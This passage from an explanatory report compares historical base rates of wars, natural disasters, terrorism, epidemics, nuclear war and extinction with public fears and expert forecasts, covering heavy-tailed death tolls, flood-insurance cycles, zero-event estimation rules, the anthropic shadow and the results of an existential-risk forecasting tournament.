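| Any war between states with 1,000 battle deaths | One every 1.9 years | over 90% | almost 100% |
| War between states with about 27,000 battle deaths | One every 7.5 years | 51% | 97% |
| War between great powers | One every 50 years | 10% | 40% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | One every 160 to 180 years | 3% | 13% |

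Whether the public looks alarmist depends on which class of war people mean. Suppose a Briton thinks a world war within five years is more likely than not. If they mean a repeat of the Second World War, the base rate is 3%, and their estimate is far too high unless they have good evidence that the present is unusually dangerous. If they mean any direct war between great powers, the base rate is 10%, which is still far below half. If they mean another war on the scale of the one in Ukraine, their forecast concerns the second class in the table, for which "likely" is about right. The war in Ukraine passed that class's threshold more than three times over in 2025 alone.

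The Ipsos question fits the great-power class best. At a base rate of 40% over 25 years, such a conflict is less likely than not, but people who expect one need only a modest reason to think the risk is above average. A conflict between world powers could also be a naval clash that ends within a week, which the count of great-power wars would leave out.

The estimated chance of a large war also depends on which years are counted. Between 1914 and 1939, a war with at least 27,000 battle deaths began about every 2.7 years, while from 1940 to 2003 one began every 12.8 years. The first rate gives a 90% chance of such a war within five years, and the second gives 33%.

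None of the polls' forecasts has reached its deadline yet. The earliest, the UN survey's one-year forecast, is due in spring 2027. Even then, people may disagree about whether the war between the United States and Iran was large enough to count.

A single outcome will also be weak evidence of whose estimate was better. Someone who puts the chance of a world war by 2031 at 3% gives a 97% chance that none will begin, while someone who says 46% gives a 54% chance. If no world war begins by then, that outcome would favour the first estimate by less than two to one. Researchers would need many forecasts about many wars to find out whether the public overestimates the risk of war.

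### Why the size of past wars is a poor guide

War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Clauset shows how strange such a distribution is by applying it to people's heights, which don't vary this way. If Americans' heights kept their current average but were distributed like wars, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people at random would see a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist.

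In Clauset's model, for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths,

share of wars with at least x deaths ∝ x^(−0.53)

In the model, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4). Deaths rise faster than frequency falls, so the largest wars account for most of the deaths the model predicts. With an exponent as small as 0.53, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite if wars had no maximum size. The world's population sets a maximum, so the true average is finite, but an average taken from a short record is unreliable.

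The average death toll of past wars can be unreliable, as the years since 1945 show. The data in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) include 38 wars between states from 1946 onward, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths each. Their combined toll of about 3.5 million was roughly a fifth of that of the Second World War. One more war as deadly as the Second World War would raise the average to more than 500,000.

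Death tolls from a quiet period can understate the expected harm from war. Clauset's model implies one war at least as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years on average. Spread evenly over 161 years, the Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths would be about 103,000 a year. That is two-thirds of the battle deaths recorded in conflicts involving governments in 2025, but none of them would appear in the statistics until such a war began. People who worry more about war than recent death tolls seem to warrant may be correctly accounting for this risk.

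### Is the long peace real?

Great powers have not fought a war against each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Historians call the period since the Second World War the "long peace", though it included many civil wars and several very deadly wars between smaller states.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the long peace is part of a real decline in violence over centuries. Several changes could have made war less attractive. Nuclear weapons made a war between the countries that have them more dangerous, trade made peace more profitable, and international organisations gave governments other ways to settle disputes. Democracies also very rarely fight each other, though this can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war.

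Clauset tested whether the long peace could be luck. He kept the starting dates of the 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, then repeated this many times. These simulated histories had no trend toward peace or war except by chance. About 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch at least as calm as 1940 to 2003, when only five wars had at least 26,625 battle deaths. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

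By this test, one would expect a long calm at some point in two centuries, even if the risk of war never changed. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion from some 2,000 years of conflicts. They found no trend in the time between very large wars, and estimated that the true average toll is considerably higher than the average in the historical record. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how readily states use force against each other by counting clashes in which both sides fired, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War,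 but only to about the level of the late 19th century. He did not find that wars had become less deadly once they began.

These results don't show that the risk has stayed the same. A test that needs another century of data can't yet detect even a large improvement, and Clauset says only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) analysed the same kind of data using wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found signs that wars became less deadly from about 1950. Tests of all wars may also miss a change that affected only great powers. Clauset raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while other regions became less so, leaving the world total unchanged.

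The long peace is weak evidence of lower risk. At 2% a year, the chance of no great-power war in the 73 years since 1953 is 0.98^73, or about 23%. Suppose someone starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% (an invented figure). At 0.2%, the chance of 73 years without such a war is 86%. After those 73 years, this person should think the lower risk has a probability of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.23), or about 79%. The chance of a great-power war is then about 3% in five years and 12% in 25, compared with 10% and 40% if the yearly risk is 2%.

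That is a large reduction, but it depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who initially thought that nuclear weapons and trade had probably changed little would end up with a higher figure.

If decades without a great-power war are weak evidence of a lasting peace, the record year of 2025 is also weak evidence that the peace is over. It had eight conflicts between states, most of them fairly small. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) mentions Pinker's thesis alongside the new figures, as if they might count against it. The evidence would be stronger if the number stayed high for a decade or two.

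Calm between two countries is also less reassuring than it seems, because they can clash again after decades of quiet. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. These gaps were heavy-tailed too. They were often short, but ranged from under a year to about 55 years.

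### Deaths or deaths per person

The disagreement over whether war has declined is partly about whether to count total deaths or, as with murders, deaths per person. The 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War were about 720 for every 100,000 people alive when it began. The same number of deaths today would be about 200 per 100,000.

Pinker prefers to divide war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes every person contributes equally to the violence, wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He sees little evidence that the size of wars grows in proportion to population, so the rate may fall only because there are more people. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states has a similar effect. Ten states make 45 pairs and 20 states make 190, so when countries gain independence, the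 rate per pair falls even if just as many wars break out.

The right measure depends on the question. Deaths per person show how likely a person is to die in a war, and by that measure a world with more people and the same wars is safer. But dividing by population can mislead when the question is whether governments have become less likely to start huge wars. Poll questions about a coming world war are about that likelihood, so a fall in deaths per person does not show that people who expect a world war are mistaken.

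Headlines about a record number of conflicts can overstate the risk of war. The 65 conflicts in 2025 were a record, but there are far more independent states now than in 1946, and therefore more governments that can go to war with rebels or with each other. The average person could still have faced a higher risk in earlier decades.

### How small wars become large

Since so much depends on the few largest wars, it matters how they get that way. A war could be intense from the start, last a long time or escalate. Clauset and colleagues compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each year of a conflict, they calculated

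escalation factor = deaths next year / deaths this year

A factor of 1 means the fighting stayed the same, and a factor of 3 means it tripled. Small differences in this factor compound quickly. A war that kills 1,000 people a year for five years kills 5,000. If it kills 1,000 in the first year and the deaths triple each year after that, the total is 121,000, with two-thirds of the deaths in the final year.

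Wars became large more through escalation than through length. Duration accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their size, and one Ethiopian conflict had killed an estimated 650 people in 25 years. In civil wars, deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, though equally large falls were about as common. Simulated wars without escalation never became as large as the largest real ones.

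Civil wars that had become very deadly tended to become less deadly the following year. The researchers conclude that wars between states lack this tendency and can keep escalating. The evidence for this is weaker, because the data include only 97 yearly changes from 18 such wars. Many of the yearly figures are also estimates, made by dividing a war's total deaths evenly among its years, which hides some of the changes.

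If wars grow this way, nobody can tell from the first months of a war how large it will become. When Clauset and colleagues tried to forecast the final size of several civil wars under way in 2008, they found an enormous range of plausible outcomes. People who become more afraid of a world war when a new conflict breaks out are therefore responding to a real change in risk, though the size of that change is an open question.

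Clauset found that, on average, a new war between states begins every 1.91 years and one as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years, so about 1 in 84 new wars grows that large. Two or three wars begin in a typical five years, which gives the 3% chance of such a war calculated earlier. If twice as many began in the next five years, the chance would be about 6%, so by this rough estimate a repeat of the Second World War before 2031 would still be unlikely.

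The calculation treats every new war as equally likely to grow, which is clearly wrong. Thailand and Cambodia could not fight a war on the scale of a world war by themselves, but the United States and China could. Nuclear weapons make the risk even harder to judge because they give leaders a strong reason to keep a clash small but could kill far more people if it grew. A forecaster who expects a world war can reasonably argue that today's conflicts involve more dangerous opponents than the average war since 1823. But a world war within five years would be "likely" only if those opponents made the risk many times higher than the historical rate.

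## Natural disasters, epidemics and terrorism compared with the record

As in war, a few extreme events cause much of the harm from earthquakes, epidemics and terrorist attacks. The base rate for each therefore depends heavily on whether the years measured include one of the worst events.

### Disaster deaths, events and damage

EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, is a standard record of disasters. An event qualifies if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

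EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) reports 358 natural disasters and 16,607 deaths in 2025. The yearly averages from 2005 to 2024 were 377 disasters and 57,429 deaths. Based on a world population of 8.2 billion, these death tolls equal 0.2 per 100,000 people in 2025 and 0.7 in an average year.

The low toll in 2025 was mostly due to the absence of any mega-disaster. A year earlier, *Disaster Year In Review 2024* (2025), from CRED, the centre that runs EM-DAT, had put the 20-year average at 65,566 deaths. Moving the window forward by one year dropped 2004, the year of the Indian Ocean tsunami, and the average fell by 12%. In the insurer Munich Re's figures, however, the 2025 toll of about 17,200 deaths was close to the ten-year average of 17,800, which covers too short a period to include the 2010 Haitian earthquake, according to ASIS International's *Global Natural Disaster Damage Topped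 $220 Billion in 2025* (2026).

Over the past century, recorded deaths from disasters have fallen a great deal, while the number of recorded disasters and the damage they do have risen. These trends are compatible, because

deaths = number of events × people exposed per event × share of exposed people who die

News of record damage is a poor guide to how many people died. Suppose that twice as many people live in the path of storms, but warnings and shelters cut the share who die by 90%. Deaths then fall by 80%, while damage may still double because warnings don't protect houses. In 2025 the Americas had 65% of the world's economic losses from disasters and 8% of the deaths, while Asia had 32% of the losses and 73% of the deaths.

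Even the damage figures are uncertain. In January 2026, EM-DAT (2026) described yearly losses above $200 billion as "the new normal for the 2020s". It then put losses for 2025 at $169.7 billion, while Munich Re put them at $224 billion.

Better reporting also raises the number of recorded disasters. EM-DAT goes back to 1900, but researchers have maintained it only since 1988, so for earlier years they depend on what other people wrote down. Suppose 400 qualifying disasters happen every year, and the records include 20% of them in 1930 and 95% today. The count would rise from 80 to 380 with no change in the number of disasters. Death totals are less affected, because records rarely miss a flood that kills 100,000 people, though they may miss one that kills 12 in a remote valley. If the old records do miss some deaths, then deaths have fallen by more than the records show.

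The record still misses many deaths from slow disasters. Our World in Data (2026), which uses EM-DAT's figures, treats the death toll of some disasters as unknown because nobody reported one. Droughts usually fall into this group, although EM-DAT cites an estimate of 71,100 extra deaths during 30 months of drought and famine in Somalia. EM-DAT also cites a provisional estimate of 16,469 preventable heat deaths in European cities in the summer of 2025, almost as many as it recorded for all natural disasters worldwide that year. People who worry about heatwaves more than the official toll seems to justify may therefore have a more accurate sense of the risk than the toll gives.

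### Deaths from terrorism

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) counted 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025, which caused 5,582 deaths, or 0.07 per 100,000 people. The toll was the lowest since 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. More than half of the deaths were in the Sahel, the region along the southern edge of the Sahara.

Terrorism deaths in the West rose by 280%, according to the institute's press release, *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). That was an increase from about 15 deaths to 57. Even if the West had only 500 million people, 57 deaths would be one for about every 9 million.

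These counts are less certain than they look, because it is harder to tell terrorism from crime or war when nobody claims a killing. About 41% of attacks happen within 50 kilometres of a border, and terrorist groups claimed responsibility for only 24% of those in 2025.

Many people far from the Sahel consider terrorism a serious danger. In 2026, 59% of Australians called international terrorism a critical threat to their country's vital interests in the next ten years, according to the Lowy Institute. The ANU National Security College's *No worries?* found that 72% of Australians rated a terrorist attack as a serious threat in February 2026. The share who worried about national security in general rose from 42% in November 2024 to 50% in July 2025 and 64% in February 2026, so it was already rising before the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

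### How often epidemics like Covid happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated how often severe epidemics occur from records going back to 1600. They measured each epidemic by its intensity:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population)

Covid killed about 3.5 million people in its first 72 weeks, by official counts. That is 2.5 million a year, or 0.33 per 1,000 people.

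The researchers estimated what share of epidemics reach a given intensity, using 395 that began between 1600 and 1945, before modern vaccines and drugs changed their course. They combined this with the number of epidemics in each year from 2000 to 2019. If a share P of epidemics is milder than some level, the chance that all n epidemics in a year are milder is Pⁿ. The yearly chance of at least one epidemic reaching that level is 1 minus the average of Pⁿ over those 20 years.

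This gives one epidemic at least as intense as Covid every 59 years on average. The table converts that interval, and two others from the paper, into probabilities.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 25 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid as it happened | 59 years | 1.7% | 35% | 82% |
| Covid without lockdowns and other measures | 209 years | 0.5% | 11% | 38% |
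| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 400 years | 0.25% | 6% | 22% |

The chance of an epidemic that kills people as fast as Covid actually did is 82% in a 100-year life. The paper's summary gives a lifetime chance of 38% for a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", but that figure is for a deadlier epidemic, based on the assumption that Covid would have killed eight times as many people if nobody had tried to stop it.

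Epidemics, like wars, have a heavy-tailed distribution. The 1918 influenza was about 17 times as intense as Covid, but in the model, an epidemic that intense is only about seven times as rare as one like Covid.

The intervals are rough. Official counts missed many Covid deaths, so epidemics of Covid's true intensity probably occur less often than once every 59 years. Modern medicine may also have made the worst outcomes less likely than before 1945. But Marani and colleagues point out that new diseases have been emerging from animals more often. If the rate of emergence tripled, an epidemic like the one in 1918 would occur every 127 years on average.

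### One survey question about three dangers

Ipsos (2025) surveyed 30 countries and asked about all three dangers in the same way. The table compares the answers with the records. The yearly average for epidemics is the 3.5 million deaths in Covid's first 72 weeks divided by 59 years. It is a minimum, because Covid kept killing people after that and some epidemics are worse.

| Danger | Deaths in 2025 | Deaths in an average year | Share who saw a real threat in the next 12 months |
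|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 16,607 | 57,429 | 67% |
| Terrorism | 5,582 | between 5,582 and 10,882 since 2007 | 66% |
| Major epidemics | no comparable count | at least 60,000 | 60% |

People rated terrorism and natural disasters as about equally real threats, although natural disasters kill several times as many people in an average year. They ranked epidemics last, but epidemics probably kill the most people on average. If "threat" means expected deaths, the public overrates terrorism and underrates epidemics.

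The order is quite reasonable if "threat" means the chance that something happens within a year. Terrorists attack somewhere every day, while most years have no pandemic. EM-DAT recorded 30 disasters in the United States in 2025, so an American who expects another in the country within 12 months is almost certainly right. Someone who dismisses the threat of an epidemic in the coming year will usually be right too, but will be unprepared when one occurs.

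People's estimates of deaths would show more clearly whether they overestimate or underestimate these dangers, but few such estimates exist. American students in the 1970s put tornado deaths at five to eight times the true number. There is no similar figure for how many deaths a year people expect from pandemics, so the evidence that people underestimate pandemics has to come mainly from their behavior.

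### Being told about a risk and living with it

People can learn about a rare danger by reading its probability or by living with it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that these two ways of learning can lead to opposite errors.

In one experiment, 100 Israeli students chose between gambles with small real payoffs. Half of them read the probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real. In one problem, which resembled an insurance decision, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons.

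Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, and students who learned from experience chose as if it were less likely. The first group gave the rare outcome too much weight rather than misjudging its probability, which they had just read.

People in the second group typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

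The same thing happens with floods. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so the chance of a 20-year period without one is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Among 100 towns with this risk, about 82 will have no such flood in 20 years, and residents who judge by experience alone will think the risk is close to zero. About 17 will have exactly one, which suggests a yearly risk of 5%, five times the true figure. One or two will have more. The average estimate across all the towns is correct, but most residents underestimate the danger and a minority greatly overestimate it.

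Later research has confirmed the difference between description and experience but suggests it is smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) and found an average difference of 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, as insurance is, and almost disappeared by the same measure when both were risky.

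Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. If they do, people are judging fairly from what they have seen and only need to see more. But Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds, but that some of the difference remained when people's samples matched the true odds.

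Reading a probability does not always make people cautious, either. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe laboratory experiments in which people tended to refuse insurance against unlikely but very large losses and preferred to insure against small, likely ones. Many said they did not want to worry about things that probably wouldn't happen. A 1% risk may be too small to get people's attention, though the 10% risk in the button experiment was not.

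People therefore seem to overreact to a danger mainly because they have recently lived through an event or come across a vivid account of one. Without either, they tend to ignore the danger, even when the statistics are easy to find.

### Flood insurance rises and lapses

Flood insurance in the United States is a good test of how people judge risk, because homeowners' decisions cost them money. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood. Towns display flood-risk maps, and buyers of homes in the riskiest areas receive this information with their documents.

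Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied flood insurance policies across the United States and 643 large regional floods. In communities that had been hit, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9%, then declined until the increase was no longer detectable after nine years. The pattern repeated when another flood came.

A new flood adds little to decades of records, so homeowners who used all of that history would barely have changed their estimate of the risk. Some may have forgotten earlier floods. Others may have moved in since the last one, so a town's residents could know less about past floods even if nobody had forgotten them. Consistent with this, insurance returned to normal faster in communities whose population was growing.

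People also bought insurance after floods that had not touched them. In communities that shared a television market with a flooded area, the increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities. It did not depend on how near the flood was or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. People seem to have been reacting to news coverage more than carefully estimating local risk. The increase also helps rule out the explanation that people bought insurance only because the government requires it of many who accept disaster aid.

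These homeowners may have overreacted, but the larger problem is probably that too few people in dangerous areas have insurance. In surveys from the 1970s that Slovic and colleagues describe, few residents of flood and earthquake areas had bought it, even at subsidised prices. Most had not thought about how they would recover, and did not expect the government to rescue them.

Slovic and colleagues suggest describing flood risk over 25 years instead of one, an approach that also made people view seat belts more favourably. Gallagher notes that insurance policies lasting several years or renewing automatically could also help, because people would keep the cover they bought while a flood was fresh in their minds.

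### Preparing for pandemics before and after Covid

Preparation for pandemics seems to follow a similar cycle, though there is less evidence for this than for insurance. The United States used much of its emergency stock of masks during the influenza pandemic of 2009 and had not fully replaced them when Covid arrived. Governments then negotiated for three years and adopted an international agreement on pandemics in May 2025, but public interest was already fading. Biological risks had lost importance in the United Nations survey, and the share of people who told Ipsos that a major epidemic was a real threat fell by two percentage points in 2025.

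A health official's career is a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic like Covid. If such an epidemic has a 1.7% chance of occurring each year, about 60% of 30-year careers will pass without one. Officials who spend money on masks and laboratories to prepare for one will usually retire before it occurs.

Floods hit different towns in different years, so at any time some people remember one. A pandemic reaches almost everyone at once, so people's errors in judging the risk don't average out. Before 2020, few people in rich countries had lived through anything like Covid as adults, and afterwards nearly everyone had. Yet adding one pandemic to a four-century record barely changes the base rate, which was close to 1.7% a year in 2019 and still is.

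## Catastrophes that have never happened

The record of epidemics is long enough to give a rough rate for pandemics like Covid. But nuclear-armed countries have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past events from which to calculate a rate for either. The risk is not necessarily zero, because a clean record could result from a small risk, or from a larger one and good luck.

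### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Surgeons face the same problem when they have performed an operation many times without a disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule. After n patients without a complication, the highest risk that fits the record, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. At that risk, a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

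(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or 3.7%, for the annual probability.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives an estimate instead of a ceiling. It starts by treating every possible value of p, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For nuclear war that is 1/83, or 1.2%.

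The table shows how well different yearly risks fit the record.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 44% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.25% |

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, although the second risk is ten times as high. It is almost equally likely at 0.1% and 0.01%, so it barely helps distinguish between them.

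Laplace's estimate also depends on an odd starting assumption. It treats every yearly risk of nuclear war from 0 to 100% as equally likely in 1945, which implies an even chance that the yearly risk was above 50%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the starting assumption matters. In their example, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer. The 3/n rule gives a ceiling of 1.8% for the risk. But an older agent harmed 0.15% of patients, and starting from that figure, they estimate the risk to the next patient at 0.022%, about 80 times lower than the ceiling, whereas nuclear war has no comparable record to supply a starting figure.

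Using the 3/n ceiling as a cautious estimate can make a danger seem less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's rate of false alarms were at the ceiling, the chance that she was ill would be under 2%. With a lower, more realistic rate, it was about 5%.

Laplace's rule has another problem, because its answer depends on the unit of time. Someone who treats the past 81 years as a single trial gets a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in the next 81. Someone who treats them as 81 trials gets about one in two. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a formula that avoids this. After T years without an event,

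chance of at least one in the next t years = 1 − 1 / (1 + t/T)

For nuclear war, the formula gives a 24% chance over 25 years. They warn that it is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and people disagree about whether nuclear deterrence is such a reason.

A count of zero also leaves out near misses. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports President Kennedy's guess that the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, that crisis alone accounts for an average risk of about 0.4% a year since 1945. The paper also cites a 2022 American estimate of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Such guesses are a reason to doubt that the risk is tiny, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody can check them afterwards.

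### Dangers without remembered examples

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argues that people who judge danger by the examples they remember may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. The evidence comes mainly from floods. Research from 1962 found that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing small floods, which leads people to take fewer precautions. The rare large flood then does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises.

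Extinction could also happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 52% chance that at least one will.

Other habits of thought can raise people's estimates. At a forecasting congress in the 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. Added detail could also make a story about how a virus or an AI system might kill everyone seem too likely.

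Yudkowsky raises the possibility that people underestimate the risk of extinction, but he does not present it as a finding. The idea would be hard to test because people's estimates of that risk depend heavily on the question's format.

### The anthropic shadow

The historical record may make the world look safer than it is, because people can only study a past that they or their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads scientists to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped out humanity.

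Their example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. On 1,000 of them there is no eruption, and everyone lives. On the other 1,000 there is an eruption, and people survive on 100. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only 100 have an eruption in their past. The survivors would see a rate of 1 in 11, when the true chance was 1 in 2. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it,

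true chance / rate among survivors = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Here the ratio is 5.5. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. With a 95% chance of survival and the same P, the ratio is only 1.03, so the argument matters little for a nuclear war that humanity would probably survive.

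The argument applies mainly to dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. Other evidence can avoid the problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) used the ages of planets to estimate the risk of cosmic disasters that would destroy a planet. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters are rare.

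Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that the factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to see if they already know the true chance, when they want to estimate that chance from what they see.

Suppose people find evidence of one eruption in the past 11 periods and compare two possible chances of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11. Among histories with survivors, this pattern is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions were harmless.

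Thomas compares this to a dog that often barks when a coin lands heads. Someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more from the dog's silence about whether the coin is fair. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple approach is probably fine.

The objection seems right, but it relies on treating one's own survival as ordinary evidence. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the related step of reasoning about chance in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist.

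The dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the 3/n rule puts a ceiling on that risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year, or 0.15% a century. The ceiling is sound if Thomas is right, but could be much too low if Ćirković and colleagues are right. In either case, it does not apply to the risks from nuclear weapons or AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

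### Forecasts in place of a base rate

Because there is no usable record of such catastrophes, researchers ask people who have relevant knowledge or have forecast other events well. The largest such effort, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute and commenters on its announcement reported these median estimates, among others, for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

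| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so the disagreement may be partly about how dangerous the world is in general.

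The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters.

Forecasts of nuclear war differ too. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5%, or about 0.24% a year. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Both figures are well below Laplace's 1.2%, but the 81-year record is compatible with all three.

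The forecasts behind these medians can differ enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems scored at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad question and three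 tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, but even individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the results offer little help in choosing between the 6% and 1% estimates.

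Unexpectedly fast progress in AI still matters to anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress, but it matters less to someone who expected powerful AI and thought people could control it. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their short-term forecasts, so they probably disagreed more about what powerful AI would do than about how soon it would arrive.

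### Which causes of extinction people name

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. A 2023 YouGov poll had asked a similar question but offered a list of causes.

| Cause | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
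| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People chose AI nearly twice as often from the list, even though respondents in that poll seem to have picked fewer causes each. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it would sound silly.

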